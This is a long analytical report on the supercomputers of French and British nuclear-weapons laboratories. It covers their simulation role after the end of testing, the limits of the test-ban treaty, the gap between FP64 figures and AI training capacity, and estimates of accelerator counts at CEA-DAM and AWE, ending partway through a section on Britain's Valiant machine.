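# Nuclear-weapons-program supercomputers in France, Britain, Russia and India

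## What do nuclear-weapons laboratories compute, and how is their capacity measured?

Nuclear-weapons laboratories design, certify or maintain nuclear warheads. For the first decades of the nuclear age, they found out whether a warhead worked by exploding one. France and Britain stopped these tests in the 1990s, and Russia and India say they have observed moratoria since that decade. The laboratories now use classified supercomputers to calculate much of what they once learned from explosions. Many modern supercomputers contain the same kinds of chip that companies use to train artificial-intelligence (AI) models, so an international agreement to limit AI development would have to address the laboratories' machines. Its drafters would need to know what the machines are for and what their published speeds mean.

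Five institutions do this work in the four countries. France's is the military applications directorate of the Commissariat à l'énergie atomique (CEA-DAM), which CEA describes as responsible for the country's warheads from design to dismantling. Britain's is the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), which the UK Ministry of Defence includes in its Defence Nuclear Enterprise. Russia has two. VNIIEF, in the closed town of Sarov, dates from 1946, developed the first Soviet atomic bomb and still designs warheads, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *All-Russian Scientific Research Institute for Experimental Physics (VNIIEF)*. VNIITF, at Snezhinsk in the Urals, followed in the 1950s as a competing design centre. India's Bhabha Atomic Research Centre (BARC), in Mumbai, works on weapons but is mostly a civil centre for reactor and materials research.

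### Why a state that does not test needs a supercomputer

France has published the fullest account of the change, mainly in CEA's *Les 20 ans du programme Simulation* (2016). This is an anniversary brochure whose subtitle calls the programme a success story, so its verdict deserves some caution. Its description of the method is more trustworthy, since the British government lists the same elements.

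The method starts from the archive of old tests. France ended testing for good in 1996, after one last campaign, and the brochure calls the old results irreplaceable because they are the only measurements of a whole weapon working at once. Each later experiment covers only part of the process. CEA-DAM also used the last campaign to test what it calls robust designs, meaning charges that tolerate small manufacturing differences and depend little on physics that the models of the time captured badly. France thus limited its task to predicting warheads chosen to be comparatively easy to predict, rather than any possible design.

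A thermonuclear weapon works in three phases (chemical explosion, fission, fusion), and physical models describe each with equations for the flow of matter, the travel of neutrons and the behaviour of radiation. The phases are extremely fast and tightly coupled, so a computer has to solve the equations together. The calculation also requires laws describing how each material responds to pressure, temperature and strain. CEA-DAM traditionally fitted these laws to experiments. In 2016 it was moving to computing them from microscopic physics and then checking them on shared scientific instruments, such as the synchrotron in Grenoble.

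France checks its models piece by piece at two large installations. EPURE, near Dijon, takes flash X-ray pictures of moving weapon materials under the conditions that exist before any nuclear reaction begins. The Laser Mégajoule covers the nuclear phase. It is designed to focus 176 beams on a target about a millimetre across, bringing a tiny amount of matter to conditions like those in a working weapon. Britain shares EPURE with France and has its own laser, Orion, which the Federation of American Scientists dates to 2013.

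The large simulations combine all of this. Programmers divide a model of the weapon into small cells. Nobody can solve the exact equations, so in each cell they use approximate ones that a computer can solve. Smaller cells bring the result closer to the exact solution. In 2016 CEA said the simulations needed tens or even hundreds of millions of cells, with billions of unknowns, and that the power of the available computer was the main limit on precision.

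Weapons laboratories seek ever larger computers because the computing a simulation needs rises much faster than its resolution. Halving the width of the cells in all three dimensions multiplies their number by eight, and usually also requires time steps half as long, which doubles the work again. Doubling the resolution therefore takes about 16 times (2⁴) as much computing. According to CEA, the French programme's computing power grew 20,000-fold between 1996 and 2010. If all of that had gone into finer cells in three dimensions, the cells would be only about 12 times narrower, because 12⁴ is roughly 20,000. In practice, some of the gain also goes into adding physics that earlier models left out.

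France's weapons computing produces a "guarantee standard", a chain of codes, with input data and rules for their use, that designers apply to a particular warhead. France went through three generations of the standard between 1996 and 2016 and used them to certify a new airborne warhead and a new submarine-launched one. People, rather than the software, do the certifying. According to CEA, the main difficulty for a country without tests is training and qualifying people who know which models to trust, while getting a number out of the computer is the easy part. New designers can no longer prove themselves on live tests, as their predecessors did, so they practise on the X-ray machine and the laser.

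Certification is also never finished. François Geleznikoff, then head of CEA-DAM, told French deputies in January 2018 that after more than twenty years a warhead's materials change so much that the laboratory can no longer vouch for its safety or performance. He said at the same hearing that simulation had cut the cost of guaranteeing the weapons by 60 per cent compared with the testing era (Assemblée nationale, *Audition de M. François Geleznikoff, directeur des applications militaires du CEA*, 2018). The evaluation he cited dates from 2000, before either the laser or the first of the programme's big computers was running, so the figure can hardly reflect what the finished programme cost.

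The computers are used to design new weapons as well as maintain existing ones, though official language tends to emphasize maintenance. CEA's *TERA*, the page introducing the French machines, lists their purposes as designing and guaranteeing weapons. Britain is developing a warhead called A21, which a government paper quoted in The War Zone's *How The U.K. Will Test Its New Nuclear Warhead* presents as the first British warhead of the era without underground tests, made possible by AWE's simulation, supercomputing and laser physics.

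Much less has been published about the Russian and Indian programmes. The same logic presumably applies to them, although their test records differ greatly. The Soviet Union carried out 456 tests at its Semipalatinsk site alone, whereas India has exploded only a handful of devices, in 1974 and 1998. A small test archive provides less data for checking models, and more computing does not make up for that. Russia also has another source of data. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* notes reports of Russian "subcritical" experiments since 1998. In such experiments, explosives compress plutonium without setting off a self-sustaining chain reaction.

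### What the test-ban treaty forbids

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the UN General Assembly adopted in September 1996, bans nuclear explosions but does not restrict simulation. Article I, as reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), obliges each party not to carry out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". The US government's commentary on the article, available online as the Federation of American Scientists' *Article I*, lists computer modelling first among the weapons activities that are not nuclear explosions. According to the same commentary, the negotiators rejected a ban on preparing for a test as unnecessary, too difficult to define and too costly to verify.

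CEA's *La mise en œuvre du TICE par la France* (2026) says that a 2016 Security Council resolution reaffirmed that the nuclear powers' simulation programmes respect the test-ban treaty's basic obligations. But the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2310 (2016)* does not mention simulation. It notes a joint statement by the five recognised nuclear powers and quotes one sentence from it, which is about explosions. Simulation is lawful regardless, because no clause of the treaty forbids it.

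The resolution also expressed the hope that an end to test explosions would "end the development of advanced new types of nuclear weapons". How new a warhead must be to count as a new type is debatable, but a ban that covers explosions and not calculations has not stopped Britain from developing the A21.

The four states stand in three different positions:

- France and Britain both signed the treaty in 1996 and ratified it in 1998.
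- Russia signed in 1996 and ratified in 2000. President Putin then signed a law revoking the ratification on 2 November 2023, as Kuramitsu (2023) reported in *Russia ‘Deratifies’ Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Russia remains a signatory, and the Arms Control Association holds that this still obliges it not to act against the treaty's object and purpose.
- India has never signed. Its moratorium is a declaration of its own, which it can withdraw.

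The treaty has not entered into force. It needs ratification by 44 named states, and ratifications from nine of them, including Russia and India, were missing at the end of August 2026, when The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) counted 179 in all. The voluntary moratoria on testing are also under strain. Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) traces the latest trouble to 30 October 2025, when President Trump announced that he meant to resume American testing. Weapons laboratories would probably keep using supercomputers if testing resumed. In France, simulation and test explosions developed side by side for decades before 1996, each improving the other.

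### What a petaflop figure leaves out

Supercomputer owners state speed in arithmetic operations per second. A teraflop is a trillion (10¹²) operations per second, a petaflop is a quadrillion (10¹⁵), and an exaflop is a thousand petaflops. Readers cannot tell from a figure in petaflops alone whether anyone measured the speed or how many digits the machine used for each number.

Peak performance is the number of chips multiplied by the most operations each could do in a second. Linpack performance is the measured speed at which a machine solves one enormous system of linear equations, the standard test for supercomputers. A good machine reaches perhaps two-thirds to nine-tenths of its peak on Linpack. Real physics codes often reach less than a tenth, as they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. Owners do not always specify which figure they are quoting. The 2016 CEA brochure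 lists one French machine from 2005 at 50 teraflops, while the CEA page on the same series lists it at 60, and neither labels the figure as peak or Linpack. A mix-up of the two measures would explain the gap, but this is a guess.

The length of the numbers matters more for AI. Double precision, or FP64, stores each number in 64 bits, which gives about sixteen decimal digits of precision. Physics simulations need it because rounding errors build up over many steps. AI training works with much less precise arithmetic, and developers do most of it in 16 bits or fewer, known as low precision. Shorter numbers need less circuitry and memory, so a chip can process more of them per second.

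How much faster a chip calculates with shorter numbers depends on its type. An ordinary processor (CPU) has a moderate number of versatile cores and will run almost any program, including weapons codes that are decades old. An accelerator, usually a graphics processor (GPU), performs thousands of simple operations in parallel. Recent models also have special units for multiplying tables of short numbers, which makes up most of the computation in AI training. Nvidia specifies a peak of 67 teraflops in 64-bit arithmetic (FP64) for its H100 accelerator, launched in 2022, and about 990 teraflops in 16-bit arithmetic, nearly fifteen times as many. Halving the length of the numbers only roughly doubles the speed of a processor without such units, and many older processors cannot do 16-bit arithmetic at all.

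Suppose two laboratories each announce a machine with a peak of 67 petaflops in FP64. One has bought 1,000 H100s, which give it about 990 petaflops for AI work, while the other has bought processors without the special units and has between 130 and 270. Their AI capacity therefore differs by a factor of four to seven. FP64 figures can also understate AI capacity, because chipmakers have begun to cut back FP64 circuitry in their newest AI accelerators to make room for low precision, and a cluster of those chips can score poorly on a physics benchmark. To compare different chips on one scale, analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same low-precision speed.

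### From chips to training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. It is a quantity and not a speed, and the formula for it is short:

*training compute = number of chips × low-precision speed per chip × fraction of that speed achieved × seconds*

Take an invented cluster of 1,000 accelerators, each with a 16-bit peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, about the speed of an H100. Let it train one model for 30 days, which is 2.592 million seconds, at 40 per cent of peak:

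1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁴ operations.

Each term can introduce error. Using the H100's FP64 speed by mistake would give about 7 × 10²² operations, a fifteenth of the correct figure. The fraction achieved tends to lie between a third and a half for well-run training on chips with fast links between them, and it drops if the network is slow or the software does not suit the hardware. The seconds should include only the time available for AI. A laboratory that used the same cluster for AI for a tenth of the month and for warhead work the rest of the time would get about 10²³ operations for AI. Because the terms are multiplied, their errors multiply too. If the chip count and the running time may each be wrong by a factor of two, the answer may be wrong by a factor of four in either direction.

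### What the TOP500 can and cannot prove

For many machines, the only public figure that follows a common standard comes from the TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers published by a small group of specialists every June and November since 1993. It ranks machines by their FP64 performance on Linpack. Entry is voluntary, and the owner runs the test and submits the result. A weapons laboratory may stay off the list to hide what it has, to avoid tying up the whole machine for a benchmark, or because nobody there cares about the ranking. Chinese centres stopped entering their newest large machines around 2020, though Chinese researchers continued to publish results obtained on them. Most of the big clusters that companies have built for AI have never appeared on the list either.

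Absence from the TOP500 therefore doesn't show whether a machine exists or how large it is. An entry shows that on its date the owner had at least the listed FP64 capacity and was willing to disclose it. The rank is the least useful part of an entry for assessing AI capacity. Entries normally name the processor and any accelerator, and a reader who knows the chip's model and the number of chips can look up the low-precision speed and fill in the first two terms of the formula.

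## How much computing does France's military nuclear directorate hold?

France has published more about its weapons computers than Britain, Russia or India has about theirs. The machines belong to CEA-DAM and are at Bruyères-le-Châtel, near Paris. The current one, EXA1, has two partitions, each made up of nodes, which are separate computers wired together to work on one problem. One partition uses ordinary processors and is of little use for AI. The other contains about 2,700 Nvidia accelerators with the same 16-bit speed as the H100. That total is a well-supported inference, because CEA gives the number of nodes rather than the number of chips.

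### The American refusal of 1965

In the 1960s the French programme wanted American computers, but American policy was to withhold the best ones. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294* (1964) set out American opposition to new nuclear forces outside NATO's control, including the French one. Late that year, officials asked Secretary of State Dean Rusk about two pending computer sales to France. In *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to the President's Special Assistant*, Rusk interpreted the policy as barring anything that would significantly help France build an independent nuclear force, or that would make the United States look like a major supplier. He had not yet decided whether blocking the computers would slow the French enough to justify interfering in trade.

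CEA was interested in the large computers that Control Data and IBM had announced in 1964, but the American government refused an export licence in May 1965, according to the chronology in *Séminaire supercalculateurs* (2013), Inria's slides on the history of French computing. At the end of 1966 France launched the Plan Calcul, a state programme to build a national computer industry, and founded a company, CII, to carry it out.

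The refusal gave supporters of a national industry a good argument, and histories of French computing often cite it as a trigger for the plan. But the plan targeted mid-range business computers rather than the kind CEA had been unable to buy, and the Inria slides describe its project for a large computer as very vague. Washington objected to weapons work in particular, and France as a whole was not short of large American machines. By 1969 it had more large computers than any other country in Europe, including seven Control Data machines from the same 6000 series that had interested CEA.

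The restriction was still in force in the mid-1970s, when Control Data applied to sell France a CDC 7600 for weapons design. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt explained the problem to Henry Kissinger in *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*. An earlier exchange of letters between the two countries' finance ministers, Henry Fowler and Michel Debré, had ruled out such exports. Fowler had relied partly on the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which forbids its parties to encourage or take part in another state's atmospheric nuclear explosions. He thought selling a computer to weapons designers could count as encouragement. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt saw little basis for this in the treaty's text and thought the real obstacle was American policy. IBM was also protesting, because officials had consistently told it that such sales were forbidden. Kissinger at first rejected his staff's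 proposal to approve a single sale, but in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford* he later recommended an exception for a Control Data machine or a comparable American one.

American supercomputers were reaching Bruyères-le-Châtel by 1991 at the latest. TOP500's *Commissariat a l'Energie Atomique (CEA)*, the ranking's record for the site, starts with a Cray from that year, followed by more Crays and then Compaq AlphaServers. Even Tera-1, the first computer of the Simulation programme, was American. The 1965 refusal therefore cannot by itself explain why CEA-DAM turned to a French supplier some forty years later. In CEA's *Tera La saga des supercalculateurs*, Vincenzo Salvetti, then head of CEA-DAM, gives a more direct reason. The directorate needed permanent access to its machines "sans entraves" (without hindrance), so it began designing them with a French manufacturer.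 A refused licence would have done far more damage after testing ended than it did in 1965.

### From Tera-1 to EXA1

That manufacturer was Bull, which has worked with CEA-DAM since 2004 and built every main machine after Tera-1. According to Salvetti, each stage of the Tera series met the requirements of a particular weapons programme. The table gives the TOP500 figures in double-precision petaflops.

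| Machine | Year | Supplier | Main chip | Linpack | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tera-1 | 2001 | HP (Compaq) | Alpha | 0.0040 | 0.0051 |
| Tera-10 | 2006 | Bull | Intel Itanium 2 | 0.053 | 0.064 |
| Tera-100 | 2010 | Bull | Intel Xeon | 1.05 | 1.25 |
| Tera-1000-2 | 2017 | Bull | Intel Xeon Phi | 11.97 | 23.40 |
| EXA1-HF | 2021 | Bull | AMD EPYC | 23.24 | 31.76 |
| EXA1-HE | 2024 | Bull | Nvidia GH200 | 90.79 | 171.26 |

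CEA has listed Tera-10 at both 50 and 60 teraflops. The ranking lists it at 53 on Linpack and 64 at peak, so CEA very probably mixed the two measures. The ranking also supports CEA's claim of 20,000-fold growth from 1996 to 2010. A Cray installed at the site in 1996 reached 53 gigaflops (billions of operations per second) on Linpack, and Tera-100 reached just over a million, a ratio of about 19,800.

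One reason the programme can use so much additional computing power is the physics of the nuclear phase. To track neutrons and radiation, the simulation must record how many particles in each cell are moving in each direction and at each energy. In CEA's example, about 100 directions and 100 energy bands require calculating some 10,000 quantities per cell at each time step. The directorate also uses its computers for other work, including studying conventional weapons and detecting foreign nuclear tests.

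CEA-DAM's computing has grown greatly, but its place in the world ranking has slipped because other owners have expanded theirs faster. The directorate's best machine ranked fourth in June 2002, sixth in November 2010 and 29th in June 2026.

The French state bought Bull from Atos, a French computing group, in 2026. Atos had run the business for some years under the name Eviden, so recent documents use all three names for one supplier. Clubic's *On ne pouvait pas décaler*, which reports the sale, calls Bull's factory in Angers the only supercomputer factory in Europe.

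The machines are only partly French, despite state ownership. Bull designs the cabinets, the water cooling and the network that links the nodes, but American companies supply the processors and accelerators. The US government could withhold these chips, as it could withhold a whole computer in 1965. EXA1 would keep running, but it would be very hard to enlarge or replace.

### The two halves of EXA1

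The older partition, EXA1-HF (for "high frequency"), entered service in December 2021. It has 6,912 nodes, each with two 64-core AMD processors, and a peak speed of 36 petaflops, according to *CEA Supercomputing Complex Site Update*, an October 2025 presentation by CEA's Gilles Wiber to other supercomputer operators (Wiber 2025). At the launch, Atos (2021) announced a Linpack speed of 23.2 petaflops.

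Two processors in each of 6,912 nodes make 13,824, but Atos and CEA's *EXA*, the laboratory's own page on the machine, give 12,960. The ranking also lists a smaller machine of the same type at the site, CEA-HFi. It and the main partition together have 13,812 processors, so Wiber probably counted both. The difference matters little for AI because these are ordinary processors, but it shows that a site's total can grow without a public announcement.

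CEA-DAM keeps a partition of this kind to get answers quickly, which Wiber called mandatory for certain codes. The newer partition is meant to save energy.

That newer partition, EXA1-HE (for "high efficiency"), has 672 nodes in 28 racks inside the existing Tera building. The nodes use Nvidia's GH200, which joins a 72-core Grace processor to a Hopper accelerator, the same generation as the H100. Wiber gave a peak of 180 petaflops for the accelerators and another 9 for the processors, with a Linpack speed of 90.79 petaflops. In July 2026 Olivier Vacus, CEA-DAM's scientific director, wrote in CEA's *Chocs avancées #20* that both partitions were fully operational.

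CEA and Eviden had announced a much smaller machine in April 2024. Their press release, carried by insideHPC (2024), gave a peak of 104 petaflops, a Linpack speed of about 60 petaflops and 477 nodes. Most of the difference comes from a later enlargement. HPCG, a companion ranking based on a calculation closer to real physics codes, still listed the machine with a core count equivalent to 477 nodes in November 2024, but to 672 nodes by June 2025.

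Adding nodes, however, would have raised the peak only from 104 to about 147 petaflops. The rest of the increase seems to come from a change in how the peak was calculated. Measured Linpack speed per node was 0.135 petaflops both before and after the enlargement, so the nodes probably did not change. Peak performance depends on the assumed clock speed, and Eviden may have assumed a lower one in 2024. TOP500 lists a third figure, 171 petaflops for processors and accelerators together, which suggests another assumption. The measured figure of 90.79 petaflops is the safest for comparing EXA1-HE with other machines on double-precision work.

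### Counting the Nvidia chips

For AI, the number of accelerators is more useful than any of these speeds. It follows from Wiber's figures and Nvidia's specification of 67 teraflops per accelerator in double precision:

180,000 teraflops ÷ 672 nodes ≈ 268 teraflops per node

268 ÷ 67 = 4 accelerators per node

672 × 4 = 2,688 accelerators

The TOP500 ranking supports the figure of four superchips per node. It lists 548,352 cores for the machine, which is exactly 816 per node. TOP500 counts each of an Nvidia accelerator's processing blocks, called streaming multiprocessors, as a core. A GH200 has 132 of these and 72 ordinary processor cores, for a total of 204, so four GH200s have 816. The 9 petaflops for the Grace processors is also consistent with four per node, because it works out to about 3.3 teraflops for each of 2,688 processors, close to what the chip can do. With a different number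 of superchips per node, at least one of these figures would not fit.

At the H100's 16-bit speed, these accelerators together reach about 2.7 exaflops, so EXA1-HE is equivalent to roughly 2,700 H100s. The latest extension of Jean Zay, France's best-known civilian AI machine, has 1,456 H100s in 364 servers, according to Clubic's *Un an plus tard, Jean Zay est le supercalculateur IA le plus utilisé d'Europe* (2026). The weapons directorate has nearly twice as many accelerators of that generation. How large a model CEA-DAM could train with them would also depend on how long it was willing to interrupt its other work.

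### A classified computer for defence companies

CEA-DAM runs a second classified centre at Bruyères-le-Châtel, the Centre de Calcul Mutualisé de Défense (CCMD), or Shared Defence Computing Centre. It serves companies rather than warhead designers. CEA had long offered computing to French industry through a club called the CCRT, but some members wanted to run confidential calculations that the club's machine could not accept. CEA therefore built the CCMD, which has been in service since 2022. It had four industrial partners in October 2025. Wiber did not name them, but according to CEA's *News 2026* (2026), Safran and Thales spoke in favour of CEA's shared centres at a trade fair in 2026.

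CEA's *CCMD*, the centre's public page, lists 768 AMD processors and a speed of about 2 petaflops, which those processors alone would account for. Wiber also listed 192 Nvidia A100 accelerators, four in each of 48 nodes, which the page leaves out. The A100 dates from 2020 and has a 16-bit peak of 312 teraflops, so the centre has about 60 petaflops for AI work, thirty times its published speed. That equals only about 60 H100s, a small addition to EXA1-HE, but an official who relied on the public page to declare the centre's AI capacity would miss nearly all of it.

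### One team for weapons and open science

The same CEA division that runs the two classified centres also runs two open ones. It designs the buildings, helps to design the computers and operates all four centres, which Wiber grouped into two facilities:

- The Tera-EXA facility houses EXA1 and the CCMD.
- The Très Grand Centre de calcul (TGCC) houses the industrial club's machine and Joliot-Curie, a 22-petaflop computer for academic research.

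Salvetti placed the TGCC in a technology park beside the military centre, but CEA, when describing the next civilian machine, puts the TGCC on the military centre's site.

The defence facility and the TGCC differ mainly in their users and rules of access. CEA's *Defence computing facilities* describes the large infrastructure that hosts EXA1 as reserved for defence programmes. The TGCC serves French and European researchers, and in May 2026 it hosted a European forum that President Macron attended. The two sides otherwise have much in common, because the division applies one software strategy to all its centres, with the same system of containers (sealed packages that hold a program and everything it needs to run). It is also introducing Kraken, a monitoring platform that analyses records of a machine's jobs and uses AI modules to act on them automatically. Staff therefore have the tools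 to see in some detail what a supercomputer is doing, whatever its purpose.

The TGCC will soon need a much larger share of their attention because it is due to receive Alice Recoque, Europe's second exascale supercomputer, which will replace Joliot-Curie. Alice Recoque belongs to the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which the European Union and participating states buy supercomputers. EuroHPC JU's *Contract signed Alice Recoque Europe's new exascale supercomputer* (2025) puts the contract at €354.8 million and lists GENCI, the French agency for research computing, as project manager and CEA as operator.

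The machine is late. In June 2026, a supercomputing conference programme, Swapcard's *Alice Recoque, shaping (post) Exascale services in Europe* (2026), still listed deployment as starting at the end of that year. By October, according to Alliancy's *Genci veut prémunir la recherche contre la vassalisation cognitive*, Bull was due to install it in the summer of 2027 and hoped to enter it in the November 2027 TOP500. The building is ready, and CEA has added 24 megawatts of electrical power to the TGCC for the machine, which should draw 12 to 15.

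Each node in the main partition will have four accelerators, and GENCI intends the machine for training large AI models as well as for double-precision simulation. At one exaflop, it should have four to five times the combined peak of EXA1's two partitions. From late 2027, the largest computer at Bruyères-le-Châtel will probably be a civilian machine with a European owner. The team that runs the weapons computers will operate it.

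It is less clear whether any military work will run on it. The owner describes its purposes as simulation, data analysis and AI. Clubic's *La France veut devenir un leader mondial de l'IA*, a report on a partnership between the government and the chipmaker AMD, lists military simulation among the machine's purposes without giving a source. One sentence in a news report is weak evidence, but military use would matter to any agreement that treated civilian and weapons computers differently.

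### Asgard, the armed forces' AI machine

France's best-known military AI computer, Asgard, is unrelated to the nuclear weapons programme. It belongs to the Ministry of the Armed Forces and stands at Mont-Valérien, a fortified site in the Paris suburb of Suresnes. The ministry's defence AI agency, Amiad, needed it to train and run models on classified data. In October 2024 the ministry announced that it had given the contract to Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Orange, with delivery due in autumn 2025. Asgard was inaugurated in September 2025. OECD's *France Inaugurates Europe's Most Powerful Military AI Supercomputer* (2025), an entry in the organisation's monitor of AI incidents, classes the event as an "AI hazard", meaning a development that could plausibly lead to harm.

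The ministry calls Asgard the most powerful classified supercomputer in Europe dedicated to AI. EXA1-HE is also classified and has 2,688 accelerators, but it is used mainly for physics, so the ministry's claim could be true even if EXA1-HE is faster at AI work.

The armed forces apparently could not borrow CEA's computers. In the French Ministry of the Armed Forces' *Bertrand Rondepierre our sovereignty terms AI means mastering technologies*, Amiad's director, Bertrand Rondepierre, said before Asgard arrived that the powerful machine his agency needed for classified data did not exist. EXA1-HF had already been running for more than two years, so he presumably meant that no such machine was available to the armed forces. That fits CEA's description of EXA1 as reserved equipment. The ministry may restrict access to its own computing less tightly. Sébastien Lecornu, then armed forces minister,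 said that it would share capacity with civilian users, as CEA had done in the 1960s, according to C4ISRNET's *France preps Europe's fastest classified supercomputer for defense AI* (2024).

Asgard and EXA1 also had different suppliers. The ministry chose a group led by an American manufacturer for Asgard, its AI machine, while CEA-DAM has spent two decades building up a French manufacturer. Both machines count toward France's military AI capacity, but rules that covered only weapons laboratories would leave Asgard out.

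### What CEA-DAM says about AI, and what may follow EXA1

CEA-DAM says openly that it uses AI but gives little detail. When Eviden delivered EXA1-HE in 2024, Jacques-Charles Lafoucrière, a programme director at CEA-DAM, said that it would meet the directorate's "HPC and AI needs" for the Simulation programme (HPC is high-performance computing). The published examples are specialised. They include the Kraken monitoring system and the use of AI to improve the processing of X-ray images, which the directorate takes of imploding materials. The X-ray work is described in an article in CEA's 2026 review of CEA-DAM's research. Wiber reported growing demand for training and running AI models, but he was speaking of the companies in the CCRT. None of this suggests that CEA-DAM is training large general-purpose models, but it is weak evidence against a classified project because the directorate could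 publish its X-ray work and keep other work secret.

CEA-DAM will probably get a successor to EXA1, though Wiber did not name one in October 2025. In his foreword to the history of the Tera machines, Salvetti promised CEA-DAM an exaflop-class computer in the 2020s. CEA had earlier described EXA1 as the exascale machine, due by 2020, but as built it has a combined peak of about 216 petaflops in double precision, a little over a fifth of an exaflop. CEA-DAM has started a new generation every four to six years since 2001. On that pattern, the next would be due between 2025 and 2027, unless CEA-DAM counts the 2025 enlargement of EXA1-HE as a new generation.

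## How much computing does Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment hold?

The most recent British weapons computer with a published speed is Vulcan, a machine of about 7 petaflops that AWE chose in 2019. AWE has since commissioned another, called Valiant. The government has stated Valiant's purpose and says it is among the most powerful computers in the country, but has apparently not published its speed, supplier or chip type. The machines AWE has described publicly would be almost useless for AI. Vulcan and its predecessor together would match a little over 20 H100s, compared with about 2,700 for the French machine EXA1-HE. Depending on its chips, Valiant could leave the British figure nearly unchanged or multiply it by a hundred.

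### From the Cray XT3 to Vulcan

AWE has appeared in the TOP500 since at least November 1998, when the list included an IBM machine there at 44 gigaflops. In June 2006 its Cray XT3 ranked 31st, with 2,652 cores and a peak of 13.8 teraflops. That machine was presumably only partly built, because Bell, Munday and Hudson (2006) reported in *AWE HPC Benchmark, 2005* that AWE had ordered 3,936 two-core nodes, about three times as many cores, and expected them all to be working by late 2006. At the same speed per core, the complete machine would have a peak of about 41 teraflops.

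The table gives double-precision speeds in petaflops for the main machines since then.

| Machine | Year | Supplier | Main chip | Linpack | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cray XT3 (as ranked) | 2006 | Cray | AMD Opteron | 0.012 | 0.014 |
| Blackthorn | 2010 | Bull | Intel Xeon | not found | 0.145 |
| Spruce A | 2014 | SGI | Intel Xeon | 0.959 | 0.997 |
| Damson | 2017 | Bull | Intel Xeon | 3.24 | 3.79 |
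| Vulcan | 2019 (announced) | Cray | AMD EPYC | not found | over 7 (measure unstated) |
| Valiant | by 2024 | not found | not found | not found | not found |

AWE has run several machines at once, so no single row gives its whole capacity. In 2010 it used Blackthorn for very large single projects and two other Bull machines, both named Willow, for smaller ones, according to Manufacturing Management's *UK's most powerful supercomputer starts work at AWE*. One of the Willows is probably the 26-teraflop Bull machine that TOP500 ranked 451st that June. Another Bull system at AWE reached 137 teraflops and was still in the ranking in June 2014. TOP500 dates it to 2010 but lists a processor that Intel launched in 2012, so either AWE had upgraded the machine or the date is wrong.

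SGI supplied the next generation, three ICE X systems that AWE had accepted by June 2014, as Alsop reported in *UK Atomic Weapons Establishment launches SGI Supercomputer* (2014). According to SGI's announcement in StorageNewsletter's *UK Atomic Weapons Establishment Advances Science-Based Program*, they were meant to improve the simulations that verify the safety and reliability of the Trident warhead. Spruce A, very likely one of the three, stood 40th in a copy of the ranking on Parallel.ru, apparently the June 2014 list. A blog post, *Atomic Weapons Establishment to build supercomputer for Trident simulations* (2015), which is a weak source, describes two more SGI machines with the option of adding accelerators. The option does not show that AWE bought any accelerators.

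Damson is almost certainly the machine described in insideHPC's *Atos to Build 4.3 Petaflop Bull Sequana Supercomputer for AWE* (2017), since the model and network match. The ranking lists it at 3.79 petaflops rather than 4.3. Its 113,832 cores would peak at about 4.2 petaflops at their advertised clock speed, so most of the difference probably comes from a lower clock speed in the ranking's calculation, as seems to be the case for EXA1-HE. The trade publication DCD reports that AWE also deployed an IBM machine with Power8 processors in 2017. IBM sold some Power8 servers with Nvidia accelerators, but DCD does not specify whether AWE's had them.

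Cray announced Vulcan on 5 November 2019. In its press release, carried in HPCwire's *U.K.'s AWE Selects Cray Shasta with AMD CPUs* (2019), Cray promised "more than 7 petaflops" from AMD EPYC 7542 processors and mentioned no accelerators. AWE chose Vulcan based on its five-year cost of ownership, which suggests AWE would be looking for a replacement by the mid-2020s.

Processors of that model have no 16-bit arithmetic units, so Vulcan could reach at most about 14 petaflops for AI, using 32-bit arithmetic, which 14 H100s could match.

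Britain's largest weapons computers have consistently been smaller than France's. In 2006 the French Tera-10 had about one and a half times the peak performance of the complete XT3. Tera-100 had nearly nine times that of Blackthorn in 2010, and Tera-1000-2 had about six times that of Damson in 2017. The gap in total capacity was probably narrower, because AWE divided its work among several machines.

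### What the Astraea warhead requires

Britain had relied on a single warhead design for a generation when the government announced a replacement, Astraea (also known as A21), in February 2020. AWE must now maintain the current warhead, the Mk4A, while it designs, tests and builds Astraea, and AWE's *Annual Report and Accounts* (2026) describes a move to managing a stockpile that contains both. AWE's computers must therefore simulate both warheads, including Astraea, a design that Britain has never exploded and that uses a new re-entry vehicle, the Mk7.

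Some of the extra demand comes from simulating in three dimensions. Bill Goldstein, then director of Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, told DCD in 2019 that American designers had used two-dimensional simulations because their computers could not handle a third dimension quickly and accurately enough. A two-dimensional calculation treats a weapon as symmetrical about an axis, which is reasonable for a new weapon but not for an old one that has a crack or a patch of corrosion on one side. Adding the third dimension to a grid 1,000 cells wide in each direction increases it from a million cells to a billion. Goldstein was speaking of the American stockpile, but the geometry is the same for a British warhead.

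American help may make AWE's task easier. Britain is developing Astraea in parallel with an American warhead, the W93, and Astraea may derive partly from the American design, according to The War Zone. The US National Nuclear Security Administration says the W93 builds on nuclear components that the United States has already tested and will need no further explosive tests. A 1958 agreement lets the two countries exchange nuclear-weapons information, so if Astraea does share components with the W93, British designers could check their models against relevant American test results. They could then trust their calculations more, but would still have to run them.

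AWE uses its computers for more than warhead design. According to Tech Monitor, it models materials from the quantum scale up to their bulk properties, predicts how radioactive plumes spread, and is Britain's centre of expertise on making improvised nuclear devices safe. When AWE chose Vulcan, Andy Herdman, its head of high-performance computing, said such computing underpins the vast majority of its scientific programmes.

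### How powerful is Valiant?

The Ministry of Defence disclosed Valiant in a March 2024 policy paper on the nuclear deterrent. In a passage quoted by The War Zone, the ministry says AWE had "recently commissioned" the machine to validate the warhead's design, performance and reliability, and calls it "one of the most powerful computers in the U.K."

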